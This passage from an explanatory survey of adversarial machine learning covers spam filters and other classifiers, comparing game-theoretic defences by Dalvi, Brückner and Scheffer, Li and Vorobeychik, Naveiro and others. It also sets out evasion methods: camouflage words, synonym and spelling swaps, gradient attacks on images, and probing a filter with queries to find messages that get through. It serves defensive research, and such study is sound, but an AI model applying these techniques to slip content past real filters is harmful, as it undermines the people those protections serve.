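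| Added words, cost per character | plain | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Added words, cost per character | aware | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Synonyms | plain | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Synonyms | aware | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

Adding words got every spam message past the plain filter at all three penalties. The aware filter missed about as many messages under attack as the plain filter had missed without one. At the lowest penalty, the plain filter caught 387 messages on unaltered mail, and the aware filter caught 388 on attacked mail. The aware filter caught the spam that had got past the plain filter only because of the added words, but it still missed nearly all the spam that the plain filter had missed before the attack.

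Replacing words with synonyms was a weaker attack, since the plain filter still caught 73 messages at the lowest penalty. But the aware filter recovered less and still missed 164. Dalvi and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is the factor that was 10 in the toy example. The words a spammer inserts almost never occur in spam, so each one raises the suspicion enormously, while a synonym for "free" is probably not that rare in spam and raises it much less. The comparison with the first row is also inexact, because the synonym experiment represented each email as a sequence of words rather than a list of words present or absent, and the table has no row for that representation on unaltered mail.

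On Email-Data, where more than half of the mail is spam, the attacks pushed the plain filter's average payoff below zero. The aware filter still caught a large share of the spam in every case and made few mistakes on legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to imitate how mail ordinarily changes over time. Both did only slightly worse than when trained on Email-Data.

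### Fewer false positives than without an attack

The aware filter flagged no legitimate mail in eight of the nine attacked cases, whereas the plain filter flagged one or two legitimate messages even without an attack. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam probably came from someone else. In the toy example, the plain filter blocks the 10% of legitimate mail without "meeting", and the aware filter releases all of it. The aware filter instead blocks a different 9%, the legitimate messages that happen to contain both words.

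A drop from one or two false positives to none is a small change in a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages, but the penalties make it count for a lot. The counts in the table imply the following average payoffs per message, where 1 would mean that every decision was correct:

| Case | Penalty 10 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain filter, no attack | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Plain filter, words added | 0.66 | 0.32 |
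| Aware filter, words added | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| No filter at all | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At a penalty of 1,000, the plain filter is worse than no filter even without an attack, because it blocks one legitimate message. Much of the aware filter's advantage at this penalty therefore depends on that message. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, who compiled Ling-Spam, had found the same problem in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. They tried fourteen vocabulary sizes at a penalty of 999, and their filter beat having no filter only at the one size where it blocked no legitimate mail. They concluded that a naive Bayes filter was not safe enough for a system that deletes whatever it blocks.

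Better evidence comes from a test on the Spambase data, in which Naveiro and colleagues compared a plain naive Bayes filter with an aware one that puts probabilities on the possible attacks instead of assuming a single one. The spammer could add at most one word. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the aware filter had higher accuracy and a higher payoff on attacked mail than the plain filter had on unaltered mail. The improvement came mainly from a lower false positive rate, and Naveiro and colleagues explain it as Dalvi and colleagues do. Adding a word reduced the spammer's gain so little that he almost never left a message alone. The improvement shrank as the designer became less certain about the attacker.

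### Playing the game again

Spammers don't stop after one attempt, so Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds on Ling-Spam, with words added at a cost of 1 each. After each round, the attacker trains his own naive Bayes model on the labels the deployed filter gave the mail, and computes his next camouflage against that model. The designer uses the same model as the starting point for the next aware filter. This model performed about as well as the filter it imitated, which they take as evidence that the attacker wasn't facing a weakened opponent.

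The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, by the widest margin at the penalty of 1,000. But the two sides never reached a stable outcome, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

The cause is the small set of words that look most innocent to the classifier. In one round, the spammer adds them to all his mail. The designer trains each new model on the previous round's spam, where these words are now common, so they no longer look innocent. The spammer drops them and uses others. They are then rare in the next round's spam, so the model trained on it treats them as innocent again, and he goes back to them.

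Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that a similar cycle can occur in adversarial training, a standard defence for modern classifiers that repeatedly attacks the current model and retrains it on the attacked examples. They study a linear classifier whose numerical features the attacker can shift by a limited amount. Some features are weak enough that the attacker can move a class's average to the other class's side. If such a feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next is zero or negative, and vice versa. When there are enough of these features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier never converges.

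Their attacker can alter inputs from both classes, which a spammer can't, but the weak features behave much like the innocent words on Ling-Spam. They also prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a stable solution in which the classifier gives those features no weight. So the endless cycle in their game comes from each player responding only to the other's last move.

### When the prediction is wrong

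In all these experiments, the simulated spammer had exactly the costs and gains that the designer assumed, and he attacked the initial naive Bayes filter rather than the running filter, which had adapted to him. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, call the second assumption a simplification. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula and colleagues object that each player can adapt only once. The repeated game only partly answers this objection, because its attacker still treats every new filter as naive Bayes. The fall from 481 missed messages to 93 therefore shows how well a designer can do against a spammer who is mistaken about the filter, when the designer predicts that mistake perfectly.

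Some spammers do not adapt. On Ling-Spam, all 481 spam messages got through the plain filter once the spammer could add words, so he could disguise every message it had caught for less than his gain. The formula therefore gives each of those messages a spam probability of zero in its original form. At the lowest penalty, the plain filter caught 387 messages, and an aware filter that follows the formula would pass all of them if the spammer sent them unchanged.

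The toy filter has the same weakness. If the spam arrives unaltered, the rule that flags only messages with both words misses 92% of it. Its average error is then 0.505, compared with 0.10 for the plain filter. A spammer who knew the filter used this rule would deliberately leave most of his mail unaltered.

Under Assumption 3, every spammer computes the minimum-cost camouflage, but the aware filter does worst against spammers who don't. Dalvi and colleagues raised the same objection to equilibrium strategies.

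The designer could repair much of this by being a little less sure of the prediction. In the toy example, if spammers who ignore the filter send more than 1 in 72 spam messages, the best rule also flags "free"-only messages, because these are 72 times as common in unaltered spam as in legitimate mail. This change flags only another 1% of legitimate mail.

Naveiro and colleagues tested a milder departure from the designer's assumptions on Spambase. They varied the attacker's estimate of how likely the filter was to flag each message, moving it away from the value the designer had assumed. A filter built for that one value did well when the attacker's estimate was close to it and lost accuracy as the gap grew. The filter that allowed for uncertainty stayed above 87% accuracy throughout, but it did slightly worse than the other when the attacker behaved as expected and the designer had allowed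 for too much uncertainty.

Another limitation is that the derivation needs the probability of each message under each class. Naive Bayes provides it, but many stronger classifiers estimate only which class is more likely, and these may need protection more. Gallego Alcalá measured the accuracy of four classifiers on Spambase before and after an attack. Naive Bayes fell from 89.1% to 77.4%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most accurate of the four on unaltered mail but fell from 94.6% to 66.3%.

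*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) builds the expected attack into the training of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by as wide a margin as possible. A setting between 0 and 1 limits how far the attacker could move each malicious example, and training minimises the loss under the worst movement within that limit, so the designer does not predict a particular camouflage. Zhou and colleagues then tested the classifier against a different attack, which moved each malicious example part of the way towards a randomly chosen innocent one, so the attack assumed in training never exactly matched the one used in the test.

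On Spambase, preparing for a moderate attack helped. With the setting at 0.5, the prepared machine was slightly less accurate on unaltered mail, at 87.0% against the ordinary machine's 88.1%. But when the attack moved the spam 70% of the way to innocent mail, the prepared machine scored 80.4% and the ordinary one 68.0%.

A classifier prepared for too severe an attack could do worse than one not prepared at all. On a collection of web pages, some of them built to deceive search engines, the ordinary classifier scored 87.4% without an attack. With the setting at 0.9, the prepared classifier scored 60.6% whether the attack was severe, mild or absent, as would be expected if it gave every page the same label.

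## When each side reasons about the other

The adversary-aware filter depends on the designer's prediction that the spammer thinks he faces the plain filter and so adds "meeting" to his messages. A spammer who learns of this prediction has good reason to leave the word out, and the designer may expect that as well.

### The toy filter, third round

The aware filter flags only messages with both words. Against a spammer who knows this and doesn't change his messages, it misses 92% of spam and has an average error of 0.505, slightly worse than if it flagged nothing.

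Spam is now back in its original form, and the best rule for that is the plain filter, which passes messages with both words. If the designer returns to it, the spammer should add "meeting" again. The designer's best reply is then the aware filter, which flags messages with both words and passes those with "free" only, so the spammer should drop "meeting". Whichever the spammer does, the designer's best reply gives him a reason to switch. The toy game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in fixed rules, though it has one in which the players choose at random.

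The designer can escape the cycle by choosing a rule that still works after the spammer has seen it. Suppose the filter flags every message that contains "free" and ignores "meeting". Adding words to a message cannot remove "free", so the spammer has no reason to change his mail. The filter misses the 20% of spam that never contained "free" and flags 10% of legitimate mail, for an average error of 0.15. Of the sixteen possible rules for two words, this one has the lowest error against a spammer who sees the rule and is willing to add a word.

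| Filter flags messages | What the spammer does | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without "meeting" (plain) | alters nothing | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |
| without "meeting" (plain) | adds "meeting" | 100% | 10% | 0.55 |
| with both words (aware) | adds "meeting", as predicted | 20% | 9% | 0.145 |
| with both words (aware) | knows the rule and alters nothing | 92% | 9% | 0.505 |
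| with "free" (committed) | knows the rule and can't get round it | 20% | 10% | 0.15 |

Planning for the attacker helps in two of these cases, when the designer correctly predicts the spammer's beliefs and when the designer chooses a rule for which those beliefs don't matter. The aware filter beats the committed one by only 0.005 when the spammer behaves as predicted, and loses to it by 0.355 when he knows the rule.

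The committed filter does worse on unaltered mail, with an error of 0.15 compared with 0.10 for the plain filter, because it ignores a word that is informative as long as nobody is abusing it. Whether it is worth using also depends on how serious each kind of error is. It flags eight times as large a share of spam as of legitimate mail, so it is worth using at a cut-off of 5.5 but not at 50.5.

### Who commits first

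In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a move first, and the other sees it and responds. The committed filter is the designer's best first move in such a game. In practice, it isn't obvious which side moves first, because filters and spam both keep changing, and researchers have modelled both orders.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues model a contest that has already been going on for some time, as a game in which the attacker moves first. Suppose a detector flags a computer as hijacked to send spam when it sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker sends fewer emails, and the designer lowers the threshold. Eventually neither has a reason to change, because the attacker would lose money by sending still fewer emails and the designer would flag too many ordinary computers by lowering the threshold further.

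To find this resting point, they let the attacker choose a transformation $T$ of his malicious inputs, knowing that the designer will see the result and reply with the best rule against it, $h_T$. The attacker's expected profit is

$$W(T)=\int_{x\ \text{passed by}\ h_T} g(T,x)\,f^{T}_{\text{bad}}(x)\,dx$$

where $f^{T}_{\text{bad}}$ is the distribution of malicious inputs after the transformation and $g(T,x)$ is what he earns from an input that gets through. The equilibrium is the $T$ that maximises $W$, together with the designer's reply. It exists if $W$ is continuous and the set of possible transformations is compact, which for numerical transformations means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. The integral usually has no neat solution, so they estimate it by random sampling and search for the best $T$ by trial and error.

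In the toy game, a spammer who has to move first would add "meeting" only to messages that contain neither "free" nor "meeting", which then pass for ordinary mail about meetings. He would leave the 72% of spam that contains only "free" unchanged, because the designer will catch it with or without the added word. The designer then flags messages that contain "free" without "meeting", which misses 28% of spam and flags 1% of legitimate mail. The average error is 0.145, which happens to equal the aware filter's error in the table.

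The model can be used to predict which features will still be useful once attackers have adapted. A feature that separates the classes perfectly today is a poor choice if attackers can change it at little cost. In one simulation, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues gave innocent objects an average value of 5 on a single feature and malicious ones an average of 1. The best classifier made errors on only 0.22% of unaltered objects. When the attacker could change the values at no cost, even the classifier's best reply let a large share of the malicious objects through. They then added a cost for each unit of change. When that cost was 0.2 of the profit from an unaltered object, the attacker's equilibrium gain was already close to zero and the classifier's error began to fall sharply. At 0.7, the error was almost back to 0.22%.

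In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton apply game theory to spam. Spammers can change words easily, but it is harder for them to change Internet addresses or the network port through which home computers send mail directly. The paper credits checks on these two features with reducing the proportion of spam in 2005. It also states a theorem that once the players reach the equilibrium, neither will change strategy even if they repeat the game, provided that each changes only to increase its payoff. Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, saw each side endlessly respond to the other's last move on Ling-Spam.

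Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, object to letting the attacker lead. If the attacker reveals how he will change the data before the designer chooses a model, the designer faces only an ordinary learning problem, which leaves out what makes these contests hard. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues defend letting the attacker lead on the grounds that the designer has already chosen the features and the type of classifier before the game starts, and afterwards only adjusts the classifier's settings as the data change. Which model is better depends on which side adapts faster. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, observe that spammers tend to get round a filter quickly, while retraining it is slow and expensive because somebody has to label many new messages. That favours a model in which the designer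 leads.

In Brückner and Scheffer's own game the designer commits to a set of weights $w$, the attacker sees them, and he changes the data $D$ into whatever $D'$ is cheapest for him. The designer chooses

$$w^*\in\arg\min_{w}\ \max_{D'\in R(w)}\ \theta_C(w,D'),\qquad R(w)=\arg\min_{D'}\ \theta_A(w,D')$$

Here $\theta_C$ is the designer's cost function and $\theta_A$ the attacker's. Each consists of losses on the messages plus a penalty. The designer's penalty grows with the size of the weights, and the attacker's grows with the distance he moves the data. $R(w)$ is the set of the attacker's best replies to the weights $w$. If several replies are equally good for him, the designer prepares for the most damaging one.

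Solving this means solving the attacker's problem again for every set of weights the designer considers, and such two-level problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found a more manageable case, in which the classifier is linear in its features, the attacker can move the features anywhere, and his penalty is the squared distance he moves them. Moving straight along the weight vector $w$ then changes the score with the smallest penalty, so his best reply turns each message $x$ into $x+\tau w$. The designer only has to find one number $\tau$ per message instead of a whole altered message. Standard solvers can then find a solution, but it may be only a local optimum, which is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall.

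### When neither side sees the other's move

Email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences, so assuming that an attacker sees every weight usually overstates what real attackers can do. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models the case in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. If the game has exactly one, each player can work it out and expect the other to play it. If it has two, the spammer may prepare for one while the designer prepares for the other, and either may then do arbitrarily badly.

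Most of their paper looks for conditions that guarantee exactly one equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer had published such a theorem in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 paper replaces it. An equilibrium exists if both players' losses are smooth and convex, their penalties are strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and each player chooses from a bounded set in which any blend of two permitted choices is also permitted. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two loss functions must also have the same curvature, and the penalties must be strong enough:

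$$\rho_C\,\rho_A\;>\;\tau^2\,\frac{c_C^{\top}c_A}{\lambda_C\,\lambda_A}$$

The strengths of the designer's and the attacker's penalties are $\rho_C$ and $\rho_A$, and $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_A$ measure how sharply the penalties curve. The vectors $c_C$ and $c_A$ give how much each player cares about each message, and $\tau$ (not the $\tau$ of the previous game) bounds half the sum of the slopes of the two loss functions. The last condition, which is more technical, is that either the players care equally about each message or the attacker's penalty for changing one message does not depend on how he changes the others.

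When the attacker can easily change his mail, $\rho_A$ is small, so the designer has to make $\rho_C$ large to satisfy the inequality, which keeps the weights small. Training data that poorly represent future mail shouldn't have much influence on the filter.

The toy filter fails the condition on blends because a message either contains "meeting" or doesn't, with no value in between. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is restrictive for such features. They suggest letting the attacker in the model use in-between values anyway, which typically makes the filter more defensive than it needs to be, but less defensive than planning for the worst case would.

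According to Brückner and Scheffer, even a unique equilibrium protects the designer only if the attacker is rational, plays the equilibrium himself, and knows nothing about the model before he acts. A spammer who can test messages against the filter violates the last condition. If the attacker departs from the equilibrium, both players may do arbitrarily badly, so playing it may be unwise for a designer who can't rule this out.

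### Attackers who answer the deployed filter

Li and Vorobeychik object that Dalvi and colleagues' attacker never responds to the robust classifier. They want a classifier that minimises the loss left after the attacker has responded to that same classifier:

$$\min_w\ \sum_{i\ \text{legitimate}}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\text{legit}\big)+\sum_{i\ \text{spam}}\ell\big(f_w(O(w,x_i)),\text{spam}\big)+\delta\lVert w\rVert$$

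The function $\ell$ measures the loss on a message whose score is $f_w$, and the last term keeps the weights small. $O(w,x_i)$ is what the sender of message $x_i$ turns it into when the filter uses the weights $w$, so each spam message in the training set stands for a separate attacker. Li and Vorobeychik assume that the sender would ideally send the message as he first wrote it, and that he changes it only as much as he must. In one version of the model, he makes the lowest-cost change that gets the message past the filter, or no change if that would exceed his budget.

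For linear classifiers and yes-or-no features, they write this as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The full program would need a set of constraints for every attacker and every possible altered message. They shrink it by using 100 typical attackers to represent the rest and by adding constraints for an altered message only when an attacker finds it. Even so, the method can handle only dozens of features, far too few to cover a vocabulary.

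Their alternative for larger problems is retraining. The designer trains a classifier, computes how each spammer would get past it, adds the altered messages to the training set as spam, and trains again, until no spammer can find an alteration that isn't already in the set. In their experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds and worked with thousands of features and any type of classifier. Retraining keeps the altered messages from every earlier round, whereas in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game the designer learned only from the latest round of spam, and the spammers could go back to words they had dropped.

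Li and Vorobeychik prove that when the process stops, the loss on the enlarged training set is at least as high as the lowest loss that any classifier could achieve against attackers who respond to it. This is because the training set already contains every spammer's best reply to the final classifier, so the training loss counts that reply along with all the other versions of his message. Reducing the training loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the loss against attackers who respond.

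The toy filter shows that the limit can be loose. Retraining starts from the plain filter, which the spammer gets past by adding "meeting". The designer adds these altered messages to the original spam and finds the best rule for the whole collection, which is to flag everything except messages with only the word "meeting". The spammer has no new way past this rule, so the process stops. The filter misses 20% of spam and flags 19% of legitimate mail, for an average error of 0.195, compared with 0.15 for the committed filter. The difference comes from messages with neither word. Retraining still counts the original spam of this kind, although a spammer who sees the rule would no longer send it, so the filter keeps blocking 9% of legitimate mail with no benefit.

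The guarantee also assumes that the designer can compute each spammer's best reply. This is NP-hard for many models of the attacker, and a real spammer may find a better reply than the designer's approximation. Li and Vorobeychik reduced this risk by starting the search from several random points, and found that a few restarts were usually enough.

All these models need an accurate description of the changes the spammer can make. The committed toy filter has an error of 0.15 because he can't remove "free". If he can write "fr3e" instead, all his mail gets through and the error rises to 0.55. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, examined such swaps, along with synonyms like "money" and "cash". Designers normally drop most words from the vocabulary, because a filter that tracks too many of them learns chance patterns in its training set. On Enron's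 email archive, dropping words made four kinds of classifier easier to attack, since a spammer could replace a word the filter tracked with one it had dropped. The lowest error required more features under attack than on unaltered mail. They suggest treating interchangeable words as one feature that records whether a message contains any of them. In the toy example, a single feature for every spelling of "free" would bring the error back to 0.15.

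### Training against the worst allowed change

A designer can avoid modelling the attacker's aims altogether by assuming that he wants to do as much damage as possible. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain, and the designer minimises the loss under the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i\ \max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\ \ell\big(f_w(x'),y_i\big)$$

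The set $B(x_i)$ contains everything the attacker could turn $x_i$ into. The designer needs to know this set, but not what the attacker earns, pays or believes. The committed toy filter is the solution when $B$ contains every message that a spammer can make by adding words. The support vector machine of Zhou and colleagues, which assumes a limit on how far each malicious example can move, belongs to the same family.

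Worst-case training can be too pessimistic. Brückner and colleagues point out that a fraudster who wants the largest profit from stolen account details isn't trying to maximise the email provider's error, and a designer who assumes that he is may give up accuracy unnecessarily. A spammer could get past almost any filter by sending a call for papers, as Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues remark, but he would sell nothing. Worst-case training accounts for what he loses by changing his message only through the boundary of $B$, treating every change inside it as harmless to him and every change outside it as impossible. If the designer draws the boundary too wide, the classifier defends against attacks that nobody would bother to make, which may be why Zhou and colleagues' classifier did so badly at its most severe setting.

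For images, where the attacker's costs are hard to state but a limit on visible change is easy to write down, this form has become the usual one. A network with thousands of inputs has no simple formula for the worst change, so the designer approximates it using the gradient, which shows how the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely:

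$$x'=x-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x,w)\big)$$

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020), this attack reduced a fairly simple network's accuracy on MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, from 99% to 62%. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small steps and moves the image back inside $B$ whenever a step takes it outside.

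Adversarial training uses gradient attacks at each step of the network's learning. This resembles Li and Vorobeychik's retraining, but they warn that their guarantee doesn't carry over when the designer mixes attacks into each training step, especially when the altered examples replace the originals. The gradient attack also only approximates the inner maximum, so a network that resists it may still be fooled by a stronger attack.

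### Dropping common knowledge

*Common knowledge* is the assumption that each player knows the other's aims, costs and beliefs, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Games in which each side has its own aims depend heavily on this assumption. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assume that each player knows the other's payoffs. Brückner and colleagues require both to know both cost functions. Li and Vorobeychik assume that the designer knows how the attacker will respond, but they also tested retraining with a wrong model of the attacker and report that it still worked well.

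Naveiro and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic in security, where opponents have good reason to hide what they want and know. Their alternative comes from *adversarial risk analysis*, a method for advising only one side, in this case the designer. The designer treats the attacker's next move as an uncertain event and assigns probabilities to it, rather than looking for an equilibrium between the two sides' strategies. To estimate these probabilities, the designer works through the attacker's decision while allowing for uncertainty about the numbers in it.

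Dalvi and colleagues' designer counted each possible original of the received message $x'$ fully or not at all. Naveiro and colleagues weight each original $x$ by the probability $P(x\to x')$ that the spammer would turn it into $x'$. The filter flags the message when

$$\sum_{x}P(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;\frac{\big[U_C(\text{legit},\text{legit})-U_C(\text{spam},\text{legit})\big]\,P(\text{legit})}{\big[U_C(\text{spam},\text{spam})-U_C(\text{legit},\text{spam})\big]\,P(\text{spam})}\;P(x'\mid\text{legit})$$

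The fraction is the old cost-based cut-off, adjusted for how common spam is. If every $P(x\to x')$ is 0 or 1, the rule is the same as Dalvi and colleagues'.

In the toy game, if the designer of the aware filter expects more than 1 in 72 of the "free"-only messages to arrive unaltered, the weighted sum is large enough to flag them. The aware filter is then the same as the committed one, even though the designer does not assume that the spammer can see the rule.

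### Simulating an uncertain attacker

The designer estimates the weights by simulation. The spammer picks the alteration with the highest expected utility, given his gains, his costs and his estimate of the chance of being flagged. The designer knows none of these exactly, so she gives each a probability distribution. The simulation draws a value for each, works out the spammer's best alteration, and repeats this many times. If the spammer turns $x$ into $x'$ in 300 of 1,000 runs, the designer sets $P(x\to x')$ to 0.3.

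The designer can guess an average and a spread for the attacker's gains and for his costs. The attacker's beliefs about the filter are harder to estimate, because they depend on what he thinks the designer expects of him, which depends on what he thinks the designer thinks he believes. The toy filter went through three rounds of this reasoning. Naveiro and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where the designer has no more information, and using a distribution there that favours no particular answer.

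In their experiments, they stop this reasoning early. They take the probability of spam that a designer who knows spammers alter their mail would assign to the received message, and assume that the spammer's estimate lies around it. A number $k$ sets the spread, and its values range from 0.01 for a designer who is nearly sure of the spammer's estimate to 0.9 for one who is very unsure.

They tested the method on the Spambase collection, which has 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and records whether each of 54 words appears in an email. They trained on three quarters of the emails and tested on the rest. The simulated spammer, who could add one word, gained 5 from a delivered message, lost 5 when the filter caught one, and lost 0.5 for adding the word. The designer was uncertain about these values, but the distributions he used for them had the correct averages.

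With $k$ at 0.1 and both kinds of error weighted equally, the filter labelled 91.9% of the attacked mail correctly, missed 17.7% of the spam and flagged 1.9% of legitimate mail. Plain naive Bayes labelled only 76.1% correctly and missed half of the spam, and its accuracy varied ten times as much across random splits of the data.

When the spammer could add two words, Naveiro and colleagues used a faster version of the method and two further collections:

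| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | plain | 72.4% | 60.1% | 6.6% |
| Spambase | aware | 90.4% | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| Enron-Spam | plain | 53.4% | 100% | 28.3% |
| Enron-Spam | aware | 82.4% | 30.5% | 13.2% |
| Ling-Spam | plain | 80.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Ling-Spam | aware | 95.8% | 5.7% | 3.9% |

Two words were enough to get every spam message past the plain filter on Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. The adversary-aware filter recovered most of the loss, but on Enron-Spam it still blocked about one in eight legitimate messages, which few users would accept.

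Naveiro and colleagues ran two tests of their filter in which the spammer's estimate of the chance of being flagged differed from the assumed value. In the gentler test, they drew the estimate from the same family of distributions that the filter used, which they conceded might favour it, and accuracy stayed above 89%. In the harsher test, they added an evenly distributed random number from a fixed range to the assumed value, and accuracy stayed above 87%.

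These tests changed only the spammer's beliefs. His gains, his costs and the limit of one added word stayed as the designer had assumed. The tests show that the filter tolerates the designer's errors about what the spammer thinks. They don't show how it would perform against a spammer who can do things the designer never considered, such as writing "fr3e".

### The computing cost and larger models

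Adversarial risk analysis is cautious, but this takes a lot of computing time. To label one message, the filter has to consider every original it might have come from and simulate the spammer's decision about each of them many times. A message with 54 words, at most one of them added, has up to 55 possible originals. With 1,000 simulations for each, the filter may have to simulate 55,000 decisions to label one email.

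Naveiro and colleagues save time by sampling the originals, favouring the more likely ones, and by stopping as soon as the evidence for flagging is clear. A sample half the size of the full set of originals gave 90.5% accuracy on Spambase, against 91.9% for the full calculation, and typically ran twice as fast. A sample one-tenth the size gave 84.1% accuracy and missed 37% of the spam, which is still better than plain naive Bayes. Spreading the work over a 16-core processor made the calculation nearly five times faster.

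Like Dalvi and colleagues' filter, the method also required a classifier that estimates how likely each message is under each class. Gallego and colleagues removed this restriction by generating possible originals of the input that arrived. Their program draws an input from a model of unaltered data, simulates how an attacker would change it, and keeps the drawn input if the changed version is close enough to the one that arrived. It repeats this to collect a number of originals, labels each with any classifier the designer chooses, and averages the answers.

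They tested this on malware detection, using 76 yes-or-no features to label Windows programs as trojan, adware, virus or harmless. An ordinary classifier was right 68% of the time on unaltered programs and 52% when the attacker could change one feature. The new method reached 66% on the attacked programs. A shortcut that treated every program one change away as an equally likely original scored 52%, the same as the ordinary classifier, so the improvement here came from modelling the attacker's motives.

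Even this is too slow for images, because a program would have to generate an enormous number of pictures before one resembled the picture received. Gallego and colleagues therefore do the work while training the network instead of when it classifies an image. Training only requires altering original images, which is easy, whereas guessing the original from an altered image is hard. They attack the training images and teach the network to give each original and its altered version the correct label, similar scores, and similar probabilities of occurring. The trained network then labels each incoming image directly.

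Gallego and colleagues adapt adversarial training to account for the designer's uncertainty about the attacker. Ordinary adversarial training uses one computed attack per image. Their version adds random noise to each step of the attack and draws the step size and the number of steps at random, because the designer doesn't know how the attacker works. It also trains several versions of the network's weights and attacks all of them, because the attacker may not know the weights exactly.

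On MNIST, the resulting network kept more of its accuracy than one with ordinary adversarial training, under both the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Gallego and colleagues also measured how differently each network rated the probability of original and attacked images. The gap was 2.20 for an undefended network, 1.76 after ordinary adversarial training and 0.07 after their method. These results come from one small network with a single hidden layer, tested against two standard attacks on one of the easiest image collections.

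## Attackers who learn about the classifier by querying it

In adversarial risk analysis, the designer assigns probabilities to what the attacker believes about the filter. The attacker can improve those beliefs by opening an account with the email provider, sending messages to himself and seeing which ones arrive. Each message is a *query*, an input sent to the classifier to see which label it gets.

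Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume a fully informed attacker. In *Adversarial Learning*, they asked how many queries an attacker needs to do nearly as well as someone who knows every parameter.

### The reverse-engineering problem

Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses but not the weights or the threshold. He has one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and he can query any other input he likes. The message he would most like to send is $x^a$, and every departure from it costs him something:

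$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i-x_i^a\rvert$$

If every $a_i$ is 1, the costs are uniform, and for yes-or-no features the total is just the number of words he adds or removes. The *minimal adversarial cost* of a classifier $c$ is the lowest cost of any input that it labels innocent, written $c(x)=0$:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0}a(x)$$

This is the cost of the minimum cost camouflage, which an informed attacker would use. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers *learnable* if some method always finds an input of this cost with a limited number of queries. The limit must be polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. The family is *$k$-learnable* if some method, under the same limit, always finds an input that costs at most $k$ times the minimum.

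The task is called "adversarial classifier reverse engineering", but the attacker only needs to find a message that gets through and keeps most of its value to him. He doesn't have to recover the classifier's parameters. If all messages were worth the same to him, he would need no queries, because he already has one that passes.

Suppose a spammer starts with a message that contains only "free" and wants to get it past the plain two-word filter. He adds "meeting" and sends the message to his own account, where it arrives. He has found the minimum cost camouflage with one query, but he still doesn't know the weight of either word.

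Queries also defeat the adversary-aware toy filter, which flags only messages with both words. The spammer sends his original message, sees that it arrives and leaves it unchanged. Queries don't help him against the committed filter, because he can't remove "free".

Some classifiers take too many queries to learn. If a filter passes only two messages and a spammer has the one that is worse for him, every other message he tries is flagged until he finds the better one. He learns almost nothing from each failure and may have to try nearly all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ words. A filter that flags a message only if it meets every condition on a list is easier to learn. The spammer changes one feature of a flagged message at a time, which takes $n$ queries, and whenever the label changes he has found a condition.

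### Linear classifiers with numerical features

Naive Bayes and many other filters are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. When the features can take any numeric value, an attacker can estimate all the weights. He starts from the flagged input and changes its features one by one to match the innocent input. The label eventually changes, and the feature he changed last must have a nonzero weight. Lowd and Meek call the two inputs on either side of the change a *sign witness*, because they show whether the weight is positive or negative.

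The attacker can use this weight as his unit of measurement because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label. He finds a point almost exactly on the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval between the two inputs. He then changes the feature by one unit so that the input is flagged by a known amount. For every other feature, he measures how much he has to change it to get the input passed again. The larger the change, the smaller the feature's weight.

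Suppose a classifier flags an input when $4u+v>10$. The attacker starts on the threshold, raises $u$ by 1, and finds that he has to lower $v$ by 4 to get back to the threshold. This way he learns that $u$ has four times the weight of $v$ without learning the numbers 4, 1 and 10, which he doesn't need.

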